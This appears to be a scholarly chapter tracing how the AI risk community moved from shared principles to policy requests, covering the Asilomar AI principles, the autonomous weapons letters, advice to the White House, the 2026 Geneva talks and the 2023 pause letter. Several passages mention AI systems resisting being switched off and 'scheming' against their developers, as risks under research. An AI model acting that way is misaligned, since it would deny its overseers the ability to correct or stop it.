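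The signatories of the Asilomar principles did not share the most important causal belief, so they were not an epistemic community in Haas's sense. They are better described as a coalition that included the AI risk community. The conference is good evidence that the AI risk community had a "policy enterprise" by 2017 only on the weak reading of that term, because the members had agreed on principles but had made no proposals.

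A coalition was still valuable to the AI risk community. Alexander described the conference as partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". In a popular talk about breaking the taboo on the subject, the speaker mentioned a young researcher who had hidden his AI safety studies from his professor, and who later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Alexander thought the conference did a great job of making everyone believe that everyone else took the research seriously, whether or not they all did. The principles would have served the same purpose, since they mentioned existential risk and superintelligence and the heads of major AI laboratories were among the signatories.

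### Signatures and legislatures

CSER counted more than 1,500 signatures on the principles by 31 January 2017, and Bartosch and colleagues report that more than 1,000 researchers and almost 2,000 other people had signed within six weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now lists 5,720 signatures, so about half date from those first six weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the signatories, along with research leaders at Google, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. They signed as individuals, so their signatures did not bind their employers.

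The famous names impressed Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly. He told Techwire that AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", and pointed out that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed. On 5 April 2018 he introduced a resolution, ACR 215. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses both houses' support for the principles as "guiding values" for the development of AI and for related public policy. The Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 30 August. Plural's *ACR 215* (2018), a legislation-tracking page, lists 73 sponsors.

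A concurrent resolution of this kind expresses an opinion and creates no legal duties. Legislators also spent little time on it. The times CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) gives for two committee hearings and two floor sessions add up to 62 minutes.

In 2023 the Assembly took up an almost identical resolution, ACR 96. The staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), found the principles as relevant as they had been in 2017 and recorded that no person or organisation had registered support or opposition. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to none. It then went to the Senate's judiciary committee, the last step listed in Plural's *ACR 96* (2023).

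According to the same staff analysis, more demanding AI bills had stalled that year in the committees that examine what a bill will cost. One would have created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence, and another would have set up a legal framework for automated decision tools. Resolutions cost nothing, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that the unanimous vote for the principles was weak evidence of legislators' willingness to regulate.

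The loose wording made the principles easy to endorse. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, told the technology site Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret the principle on beneficial intelligence "in many ways". A legislature can endorse a text like that without changing what it does, since almost nobody opposes safe AI or healthy exchanges with scientists.

Some readers have read more into the principles than they contain. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Asilomar AI Principles*, a draft encyclopedia entry, describes them as stressing "proactive regulation" and urging nations and corporations to refrain from certain military uses of AI. The word "regulation" does not appear in the principles, which the entry reprints in full below its summary.

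### Principles without an enforcer

In early 2017, Gizmodo criticized the list for having no provision for enforcing or updating the principles and no call for government oversight, so developers could violate them without consequences. Bartosch and colleagues, writing for the Federation of German Scientists, argued that societies can control a grave danger only if they act before its momentum becomes irreversible, and they took nuclear strategy and climate policy as models. In their view, the Asilomar principles failed this test because they were voluntary, left their key terms undefined, and assumed that AI would continue to advance. They also doubted that scientists could cooperate freely when companies and security services set much of the research agenda.

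The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals", as it wrote in its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). It never claimed that they would prevent a catastrophe, so part of the German criticism faults the list for failing at something it was not meant to do. The remaining question is whether the principles changed anyone's behaviour.

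Blue and Hogan offer two pieces of evidence that principles like these do not constrain companies. The first is a 2023 review of 47 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which concluded that business norms of competitiveness and secrecy undermine principles such as fairness and transparency in practice. The second is that Google fired the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, although Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Google's research leaders had endorsed the Asilomar principles, which recommend "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency". This evidence is not conclusive, because the review covers principles in general and the two departures might have happened under any code. But the Google case does illustrate the problem with the wording, which is so loose that nobody could show the company had violated it.

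The AI principles of 2017 had weaker backing than the recommendations of an earlier conference at Asilomar. In February 1975, 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met there to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had already voluntarily halted some of this research, and the meeting recommended specific biological and physical barriers to contain the new organisms. By 1976 the National Institutes of Health had made these recommendations conditions of its research grants, so a biologist who ignored them could lose funding. No public funder backed the AI principles, and much of the leading AI research took place in companies that did not depend on grants. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, later warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for the 1975 approach.

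Blue and Hogan also object that the 2017 conference was invitation-only and that prominent critics of the industry such as Gebru and Joy Buolamwini were absent. A wider guest list would have made the process fairer, but under the 90 percent rule it would probably have made the text even vaguer, because more points of view would have meant more possible objections. Critics who want both broader participation and firmer commitments would have to give up the near-unanimity that made the list impressive.

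Lin defended norms that have no legal force. He told Gizmodo that the United States had not joined the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines but kept to it anyway, because violating such a strong norm would have serious consequences. The example is weaker now, since the United States agreed in 2024 to supply such mines to Ukraine. Most of the world's governments had also written the landmine norm into a treaty, which gave it much more support than the Asilomar principles had from a list of signatures. But Lin also saw the limits of norms. A few months after the conference, he told Conn that principles were much better than nothing, but that people were "in for a rough ride" if these were their main defence.

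A better defence is that the principles made later agreements easier. Even Blue and Hogan, who consider the principles a harmful diversion, accept that they helped to set the agenda for later frameworks. Bartosch and colleagues list two early effects: the University of Montreal's public process for writing its own AI principles, and a threat by some 60 scientists from 30 countries to boycott the South Korean institute KAIST over its work with an arms company. The link to Montreal is plausible because Bengio worked there and had signed the Asilomar principles. The boycott probably owed more to the separate campaign against autonomous weapons.

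The clearest case came in March 2023, when FLI published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", described the principles as widely endorsed, and said that this level of planning was not happening. FLI could present its demand as following from principles that leading researchers had already accepted. The letter has 31,810 signatures, more than five times as many as the principles, though it appeared when ChatGPT had made AI front-page news. None of the leading laboratories announced a pause in response.

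## The first specific requests to governments, 2015 to 2019

Eighteen months before the Asilomar conference, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter calling for a ban, which went further than any of the 23 principles. Over the next three years, people worried about advanced AI also answered a White House consultation, gave evidence to two British parliamentary committees, and addressed American governors and the United Nations. A minority of these texts pass the three-part test for an ask.

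### The weapons letter of July 2015

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans choose their targets. The signatories thought that armies could deploy autonomous weapons within years, and that an arms race was almost inevitable if any major power pushed ahead. They argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons need no rare or costly materials, so every significant army could mass-produce them and they would soon reach terrorists and warlords. The signatories also feared that AI weapons might cause a public backlash against AI in general.

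The letter's last sentence calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" to prevent the arms race, but doesn't specify who should impose it. In the press release, Robohub's *World’s leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), the organisers urge the United Nations to support a ban, and Toby Walsh compares it to the existing one on blinding lasers. The laser ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members had discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva that April. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) also describes the letter as addressed to the UN.

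The letter therefore passes the test only when read together with the press release. People can argue about what "offensive" or "meaningful human control" means, and a treaty would have to define both, but anyone can check whether states have adopted a treaty banning such weapons.

Walsh said that the signatories supported a call that humanitarian organisations had already made, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of such organisations, welcomed them as recruits to its growing movement. The letter does not mention superintelligence, which helps explain its wide appeal. Over a thousand AI and robotics researchers had signed by the time of the press release. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots later reported 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from researchers, and the Future of Life Institute's page now lists 34,378.

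The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Max Tegmark, two of CSER's founders, and Oren Etzioni, who argued publicly the following year that superintelligence was not a threat worth worrying about soon. Stuart Russell, who helped to draft the letter, planned to give a talk called "Killer robots, the end of humanity, and all that" the day after its release, but the letter itself covers only autonomous weapons.

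Four months earlier, in March 2015, Sam Altman had written on his blog that the United States and all other governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. Altman then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and co-founded OpenAI later that year. He suggested that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and that beyond a certain checkpoint they might have to work on computers with no connection to the outside world. He did not define the checkpoint or choose an agency, so his post was less specific than Hibbard's draft of 2003. It was still closer to a request for rules on superintelligence than anything MIRI or FHI sent to a government in the next two years.

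### Replies to the White House

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for information on AI, including its safety and control, in voluntary replies of up to 2,000 words. Those who replied were giving advice, which takes less initiative than approaching a government uninvited, but a few replies also contained requests for the government.

The office published the answers in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Nick Bostrom, replying for FHI, wrote that regulating AI because of long-term dangers would be "extremely premature and undesirable", since existing systems were nowhere near powerful enough to threaten society on that scale. He recommended that the government fund technical safety research and highlighted four topics:

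- how to keep a system behaving well when it receives little feedback
- how to remove its incentive to resist interruption
- how to stop it from taking its objective too literally
- how to infer people's values from their imperfect behaviour

He also recommended that the government's subcommittee on AI consult groups that studied the risks, FHI among them.

Bostrom said that in the previous year FHI had already informally advised the British Prime Minister's Office, an American intelligence research agency, and the foreign ministries of Finland, Japan and Singapore. FHI may have asked for more in private, but its public advice was to fund research and not to regulate.

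MIRI also recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", arguing that experts were highly uncertain about the future of AI and that AI research could save lives and solve social problems in the near future. This was a milder case than Yudkowsky's in 2001, since it didn't claim that legislators couldn't write a useful rule. MIRI thought technical research was the best available tool, and divided it into work on giving AI systems the right goals, making them pursue those goals reliably, and making them safe in spite of design errors. In the long term, it wanted policymakers to use incentives to get developers to cooperate instead of racing, but it did not say what the incentives should be.

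The Future of Life Institute went further when its co-founder Anthony Aguirre proposed that funders spend at least 5 percent of all AI funding on making systems robust, interpretable, safe and aligned with human values. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, so its share would have been around $55 million a year. Aguirre did not single out the federal government, but he was answering its question about what it, universities and philanthropies could do, so his proposal can be read as a specific request to government.

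It is also a request for research money. A government that agreed would pay for more safety research, but developers would not have to do anything differently. The research-only strategy had never ruled out public funding, and McGinnis had recommended it in 2010, so a request like this is weak evidence that the community had moved towards regulation.

Aguirre's other request was for the United States to support international agreements on weapons "to keep humans in the loop". DeepMind was more exact, backing a treaty to ban weapons that find targets and use lethal force without meaningful human control, and recommending that the American government support all efforts towards it. This is the clearest request in these four replies for anything other than money or consultation. The replies from FHI and MIRI do not mention weapons.

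By July 2016, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, two of the main organisations, shared one long-term policy goal. Both wanted policies to encourage developers to work together, "perhaps through multinational and multicorporate collaborations", to discourage a race. Their wording is so similar that one of them probably copied the other, or they shared a draft. But neither proposed an action that would achieve the goal, so it was at most a principle, similar to the one on avoiding races that the Asilomar conference produced six months later.

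Others were more willing to suggest controls. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton opposed a complex regulatory system but wanted the government to consider approval procedures for AI research like those for research on human subjects. The reply printed just before FHI's proposed requiring developers to disclose the purpose and methods of all advanced AI systems. It also recommended research on detecting hidden systems by their use of energy, chips and network capacity, an idea similar to Hibbard's plan to police hardware.

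Opponents of regulation found the research-only position useful. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, as saying that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The center then quoted the Future of Life Institute's view that the best way to win the race between technology and wisdom was to support safety research, not to impede the technology.

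### The White House report of October 2016

The US government published its conclusions on 12 October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). According to the covering letter, machines were very unlikely to match humans' broad intelligence within 20 years. The council's technology committee judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that near- to medium-term policies should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, the committee thought the government should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

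This argument works only if every useful preparation for superintelligence is either worth making anyway or quick to make later. A licensing agency or a verification treaty might take ten years to set up, so a government that took the fears seriously would have a reason to start early. But FHI and MIRI could not easily raise this objection, since they had just advised the same government not to regulate. MIRI called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. The committee and the two institutes disagreed about how much superintelligence mattered, but they largely agreed on what the government should do about it in 2016.

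In an interview with *Wired*, Barack Obama, like the committee, assumed that there would be time to act after signs appeared that general intelligence was approaching. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show this, and expected that people would see it coming over several decades and work out what to do.

The White House also published a plan for federal AI research. The plan made safety and security one of its strategies and discussed long-term value alignment, but did not reserve 5 percent of the money for them. According to FedScoop's *White House unveils new goals for AI*, the administration called for a government-wide policy on using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which is very different from supporting a treaty against them.

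MIRI has changed its advice a great deal since then. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, written in reply to a later request from Washington, asks for more government capacity, coordination with China, and restrictions on the spread of dangerous AI.

### Evidence to the British Parliament

FHI researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2016, and FHI contributed to the House of Lords inquiry into AI that began in 2017. In such inquiries, a parliamentary committee invites evidence, questions witnesses and then decides for itself what to demand of the government.

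The Commons committee thought it too soon for sector-wide regulations. It recommended a standing commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute, to examine the technology's social, ethical and legal effects. This was a specific request, since it named an institution and its task, but it came from the committee rather than from AI risk advocates. The government did not create the commission in that form, but in late 2017 it announced an advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

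In April 2018 the Lords committee likewise advised against blanket regulation of AI, but it made a specific demand about weapons. The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Almost no existing machine could do that, so a government using this definition could renounce autonomous weapons without giving anything up. The committee wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree within eight months on a definition closer to the ones other countries used. The ministry refused to change its definition.

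This demand specified who should do what by when, and the ministry answered it clearly. The AI risk community's own requests in these years were all harder to judge.

### Musk, the company founders and the malicious use of AI

On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation, and that governments, which usually regulate after a disaster, should regulate AI before one. He wanted an agency that would first learn what AI developers were doing and then write rules to protect the public. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk replied that the first step would be to learn about it.

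Unlike the weapons letter, Musk's request was about the danger that most concerned the AI risk community, and he made it directly to elected officials. But it wasn't clear which government should act, since governors cannot create a federal agency and Musk did not propose one for any particular state. He also did not say what powers the agency should have beyond gathering information and later making rules. In 2014, he had said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. Congress did not create an AI regulator after either speech.

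A month after the governors' meeting, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, wrote to the CCW. Its members had by then set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, but had cancelled the group's first meeting because some states had not paid their contributions. The founders urged the member states to work harder to prevent an arms race and find a way to protect everyone from these weapons. Newspapers reported a call for a ban, and Walsh, who released the letter, did want one, but the founders did not request a ban or any other specific measure in the letter. The 2015 letter had called for a ban but was not addressed to any particular body.

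In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute collected signatures for a pledge not to help develop or make lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge also called on governments, again without naming any, to adopt strong norms and laws against these weapons. Its main commitment applied to the people and companies that signed, who could keep it without waiting for governments to act.

FHI and CSER had meanwhile joined OpenAI and several other organisations in writing *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in February 2018. Its 26 authors covered threats from AI that already existed or was plausible within five years, such as automated hacking, drone attacks and convincing fake videos, but not loss of control. They first recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses. Their other main recommendations were that researchers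 take possible misuse seriously, that the field learn from areas such as computer security, and that more kinds of people join the discussion.

Only the first of these is mainly about government, and it does not name a ministry or a law, so a minister could claim to have followed it by meeting some researchers twice a year. The authors were more concrete about questions for further study, including whether to assess the risks of some AI research before publishing it. Nineteen months after the reply to the White House, FHI had moved from asking governments for research money to advising them on threats from current technology, but not to making specific demands.

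### Which requests pass the test

| Request | Addressee | Act requested | AI concerned | An ask? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's blog post, March 2015 | US and all other governments | Regulate development, inspect capabilities | Superintelligence | In part, no thresholds or agency | No such law followed |
| Future of Life Institute weapons letter, July 2015 | None in the letter, the UN in the press release | Ban offensive autonomous weapons | Weapons feasible within years | Yes, with the press release | Talks, no ban |
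| FHI's reply, 2016 | White House | Fund safety research, consult experts | Mainly future AI | No, invited advice and a plea for money | Report backed research |
| MIRI's reply, 2016 | White House | Support research, avoid broad regulation, encourage cooperation | Mainly future AI | No, invited advice | Report broadly agreed |
| Future of Life Institute's reply, 2016: funding | Funders, including the federal government | Spend 5 percent of AI funding on safety | Current and future AI | Yes, for research money | No such share in the federal plan |
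| Future of Life Institute's reply, 2016: weapons | US government | Support agreements to keep humans in the loop | Weapons | Yes, loosely | US later opposed binding rules |
| DeepMind's reply, 2016 | US government | Support a treaty ban | Weapons | Yes | US later opposed binding rules |
| FHI evidence to the Commons and Lords, 2016 to 2017 | Parliamentary committees | Advice for the committees' own recommendations | Current and future AI | No, invited evidence | Both committees opposed general regulation |
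| Musk's speech, July 2017 | State governors | Create a regulator | Advanced AI | In part, no particular government | No federal regulator |
| Founders' letter, August 2017 | CCW member states | Prevent an arms race, protect civilians | Weapons | No, no definite act | Expert talks began in November |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | Policymakers in general | Work with researchers | Existing and near-term AI | No | Nothing definite to accept or refuse |

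Hibbard's draft contains the earliest request, and Altman's post also came before the weapons letter. But the first clear request that several organisations supported was for a weapons ban. Until 2018 it was also the only request with such support that would have stopped anyone from building anything. Requests about loss of control were for research money, cooperation among developers, or a regulator whose powers nobody had described.

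The weapons campaign had experienced allies, an earlier ban to copy and a treaty body that was already discussing the subject. People could join it without agreeing on when superintelligence would arrive. They could see it as practice for controlling more powerful AI, and the Future of Life Institute told the White House that an agreement might avoid or slow a "spiraling race dynamic" in weapons. But a treaty on armed drones would do little to stop a civilian laboratory from losing control of its systems. The proposed ban was popular with people who rejected the fear of superintelligence, and FHI and MIRI left it out of their replies. Parts of the community were therefore willing to make demands of states, but the campaign was far from a common policy on the danger that had brought the community together.

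### The weapons request up to November 2026

States have still not met the 2015 request. The CCW's expert group agreed on eleven non-binding principles by 2019, but the convention's members failed to start treaty negotiations at their 2021 review conference. Support for a treaty grew in other parts of the UN, where a few opponents cannot block a vote. Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

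The Future of Life Institute was still part of the campaign in September 2026, when it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. According to the institute, ministers and UN officials at the forum called on states to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument at the CCW's review conference that November. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called on states to negotiate an instrument.

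The conference ended in Geneva early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed one, and around a hundred wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and the convention needs the consensus of its 128 parties. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, and that delegates spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words.

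They agreed that the expert group should spend two years developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a "significant achievement" and insists that a binding treaty is still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The decision did not grant the September request, but it went further than another round of discussion, because the group now has to produce a text and had already agreed on possible elements for one. However, any state that opposed binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

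The request has become more precise. The 2015 letter called for a ban on "offensive" autonomous weapons, a word that armies could interpret as they liked. The Red Cross now wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict all others.

The 2015 signatories were right about how fast the technology would develop. Diplomats in Geneva were already worried about the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out, though, that public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

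InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials think supporters of a ban should be ready to consider negotiating outside the CCW. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s, when the CCW produced only limited restrictions, and had the Ottawa Treaty by 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could give supporters most of the text they want, but it would not bind the military powers whose arms race the signatories of the 2015 open letter hoped to prevent.

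## Whether the policy agenda really came last

By the end of 2018 the people who feared losing control of advanced AI had institutes, a research agenda and a list of principles, but they did not yet have a request to governments that addressed this fear and had the support of several of their organisations. This suggests that the policy enterprise was the last of Haas's four features to arrive, provided the other three were already there. One of those three, agreement on how to judge claims, may still be missing.

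### Values: a category for the worst disasters

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the community's values their standard form. He sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk threatens everyone, and humanity cannot recover from it. His example of a global danger that humanity can endure was the thinning of the ozone layer, the problem that had brought Haas's atmospheric scientists together.

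Bostrom made the value judgement separately from the definition, in a rule of thumb he called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Someone who accepts the rule will often give reducing a small chance of extinction priority over preventing a certain but recoverable harm. Bostrom also argued that people had learned to live with epidemics, wars and dangerous animals by trial and error, which does not work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it.

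AI was not yet the main worry. In Bostrom's rough ranking of the ways a sudden disaster could end intelligent life, "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. He also recommended a framework for international action against existential risks, and accepted that a powerful state might have to act alone as a last resort. Neither policy suggestion was specifically about AI, and he did not say which body should set up the framework.

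Yudkowsky was already writing about AI as an existential risk in 2001, and his 2008 chapter appeared in a book that Bostrom co-edited. The founders of SIAI and FHI therefore shared these values within a few years of starting work. The values may have become less common as the community grew. Shazeda Ahmed began studying the community in 2022. She told the philosophy podcast Overthink, in *Episode 101*, that not all of her interviewees identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or believed in longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Some people she met wore the movement's merchandise and said they just liked the community.

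### Causal beliefs: the danger but not the remedy

The fear of uncontrollable machines is older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines brought "the dominance of the machine" nearer. SIAI and FHI turned this fear into a causal argument. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Bostrom added in 2012 that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone would not make it kind. His 2014 book combined these claims, so newcomers could learn the argument from one source.

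People in the community still disagreed about how fast AI would take off and how likely disaster was. This does not rule them out as an epistemic community, since Haas expects members to debate intensely and form a new consensus when new information arrives. But he also expects their causal beliefs to link policies to results, and the community agreed much less about those links.

Two people may both believe that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone and still disagree about whether a government should impose a pause in AI development. If developers stop training larger models for two years while chips keep improving, they can use much more computing power at once when they resume, and AI may improve in a sudden jump. Altman used this "overhang" argument in February 2023 to suggest that building advanced AI sooner might be safer, because progress would then be more gradual. Someone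 who thinks that safety research mainly needs time will expect the same pause to help.

### How the community judges claims

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, examines how the community's social, intellectual and organisational habits keep it going. In the podcast transcript *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed explains that they chose the subject because of the money that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving away. They looked at grants from his FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Some recipients were computer science professors who used the money to take a semester off teaching, apparently without asking what ideas lay behind it.

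The researchers then analysed four parts of the community's work: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. In their introduction, they imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums. People like this carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

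Ahmed told Overthink that members of the AI safety community post research on forums without peer review, and that others quickly build on it because they feel the matter is urgent. She also said the community defines AI safety so loosely that it can hardly point to measurable signs of having made a system safer. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, in its announcement of a talk by Ahmed, mentions a second project on how people do alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Ahmed asked these researchers how they knew they were making progress.

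The Future Fund's prizes show how unusual the standards could be. In September 2022 the fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its own probability estimates. One estimate was a 15 percent chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, people would lose control of it and go extinct or permanently decline. Entrants could use any kind of evidence. The aim was to change the minds of people whose judgement the fund already trusted.

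Ahmed and her colleagues call AI safety an "epistemic community", by which they mean a community with clearly defined shared values and ways of producing knowledge. This definition is looser than Haas's and does not require a common policy, so the label is not evidence that the community had one. Their material dates from 2022 and later, which makes it weak evidence about 2015. They were also not neutral observers. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* about power in AI. According to Hendrix, contributors to the issue reviewed one another's papers, partly because earlier reviewers had found such work too negative about the field. This procedure has some of the weaknesses that critics see in the AI safety forums. But people inside the field readily confirm that forum research bypasses peer review, so the procedure casts little doubt on that observation.

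### Were the standards of validity still unsettled?

The policy agenda did not come last if the community took it up before agreeing on how to test its claims. The clearest evidence for this view is the field's long dispute over publishing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Joining the Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

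Outsiders have found this hard to respect. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". But Peter Haas requires only that a community have its own internal tests. He contrasts this with the view of Ernst Haas, another political scientist, who wanted epistemic communities to test their beliefs against standards they share with the wider world. Peter Haas also observes that a community's tests and credentials keep outsiders from joining, much as the Alignment Forum's rule does. Academics' suspicion therefore does not prove that the community lacked standards.

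Disagreement among the movement's own members is better evidence. In 2013 MIRI had chosen to work on mathematics, where a proof settles a question. In 2016 Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed experiments on ordinary machine learning systems. It was not obvious that people who trusted one kind of result would accept the other. Participants interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a qualitative study of safety specialists' views, said the movement's mistakes included relying too much on theoretical argument, and many criticised MIRI.

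The dispute about where to publish also continued inside the field. David Krueger, an AI professor who worries about existential risk, asked colleagues why they avoided academic venues. According to Transformer, they usually answered that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. A reader replying to the LessWrong post *Publish or perish* argued that some important technical work cannot be explained to people who have not spent time learning the subfield. The reader agreed that many forum posts were not clear enough, but did not think peer review was necessarily the solution.

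Experiments have not ended the argument either. According to Transformer, a group of researchers warned that studies of "scheming" (an AI system secretly working against its developers) could repeat the mistakes of ape language research fifty years ago. Researchers who expect to find a certain kind of behaviour may read too much into what they see. These critics take the risk seriously, and Transformer gets most of its money from one of the field's largest funders, so it is hard to dismiss either as a hostile outsider.

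From about 2009, when LessWrong began, people at SIAI, FHI and later Open Philanthropy shared some habits of argument. They wrote down probabilities, explained their reasoning in public, accepted arguments from people without credentials, and tried to change their minds as much as the evidence warranted. If one person put the chance of disaster at 10 percent and another put it at 80 percent, they could at least find the step in the argument where they disagreed.

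That is a common way of expressing disagreement, but it does not establish what evidence should resolve it. Ozone scientists had computer models that both sides of a dispute accepted. AI researchers had nothing like them, and some doubted that an argument without an experiment should count at all. So the community had only minimal standards of validity when it began to work on policy, and a decade later it still had not settled the fuller standards that Haas's definition requires.

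### Four candidate dates for a common agenda

When the policy agenda began depends on how many people must share it. Adler's arms control experts were a community despite their factions, so an AI policy can count as common if factions that disagree about other things still support it. The policy should also concern the danger that brought the community together. On the strong reading of "policy enterprise", it must include requests that people could see a government grant or refuse.

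| Date | Text | About losing control of AI? | A checkable request to governments? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Autonomous weapons letter and press release | No | Yes | Wide, but FHI and MIRI did not mention weapons in their advice of 2016 |
| 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | In part | No | Very wide, including people who doubted the danger |
| 2018 | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | No | No | FHI, CSER, OpenAI and others |
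| 2023 | Pause letter and related proposals | Yes | In part | Wide, with important refusals |

The date when the policy agenda began depends on what counts as one. Parts of the community first made a joint demand of states in 2015, and the first broad agreement on any text about superintelligence came in 2017. By 2018 several leading organisations were advising policymakers together, but their report left out loss of control. In 2023, for the first time, a large part of the community wanted governments to restrain the development of advanced AI. As late as December 2022, the researcher Katja Grace published an essay to persuade her colleagues that slowing AI down was worth considering.

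### What people asked for in 2023, and who refused

In its pause letter of March 2023, FLI called on governments to impose a moratorium if AI laboratories did not quickly agree to stop for six months. It also called for new AI regulators, oversight of large collections of computing power, audits, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. In April it expanded these points into a policy brief with seven recommendations. The letter only partly meets the test for an ask because it did not single out a government, but its six-month period and its comparison with GPT-4 were specific enough for readers to check.

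Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for *Time* he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with a ceiling on computing power that governments would lower over time. He wanted states to enforce the halt by tracking chips and, if necessary, bombing rogue data centres. By 2023 he no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time, and he was asking for the kind of ban he had dismissed in 2001.

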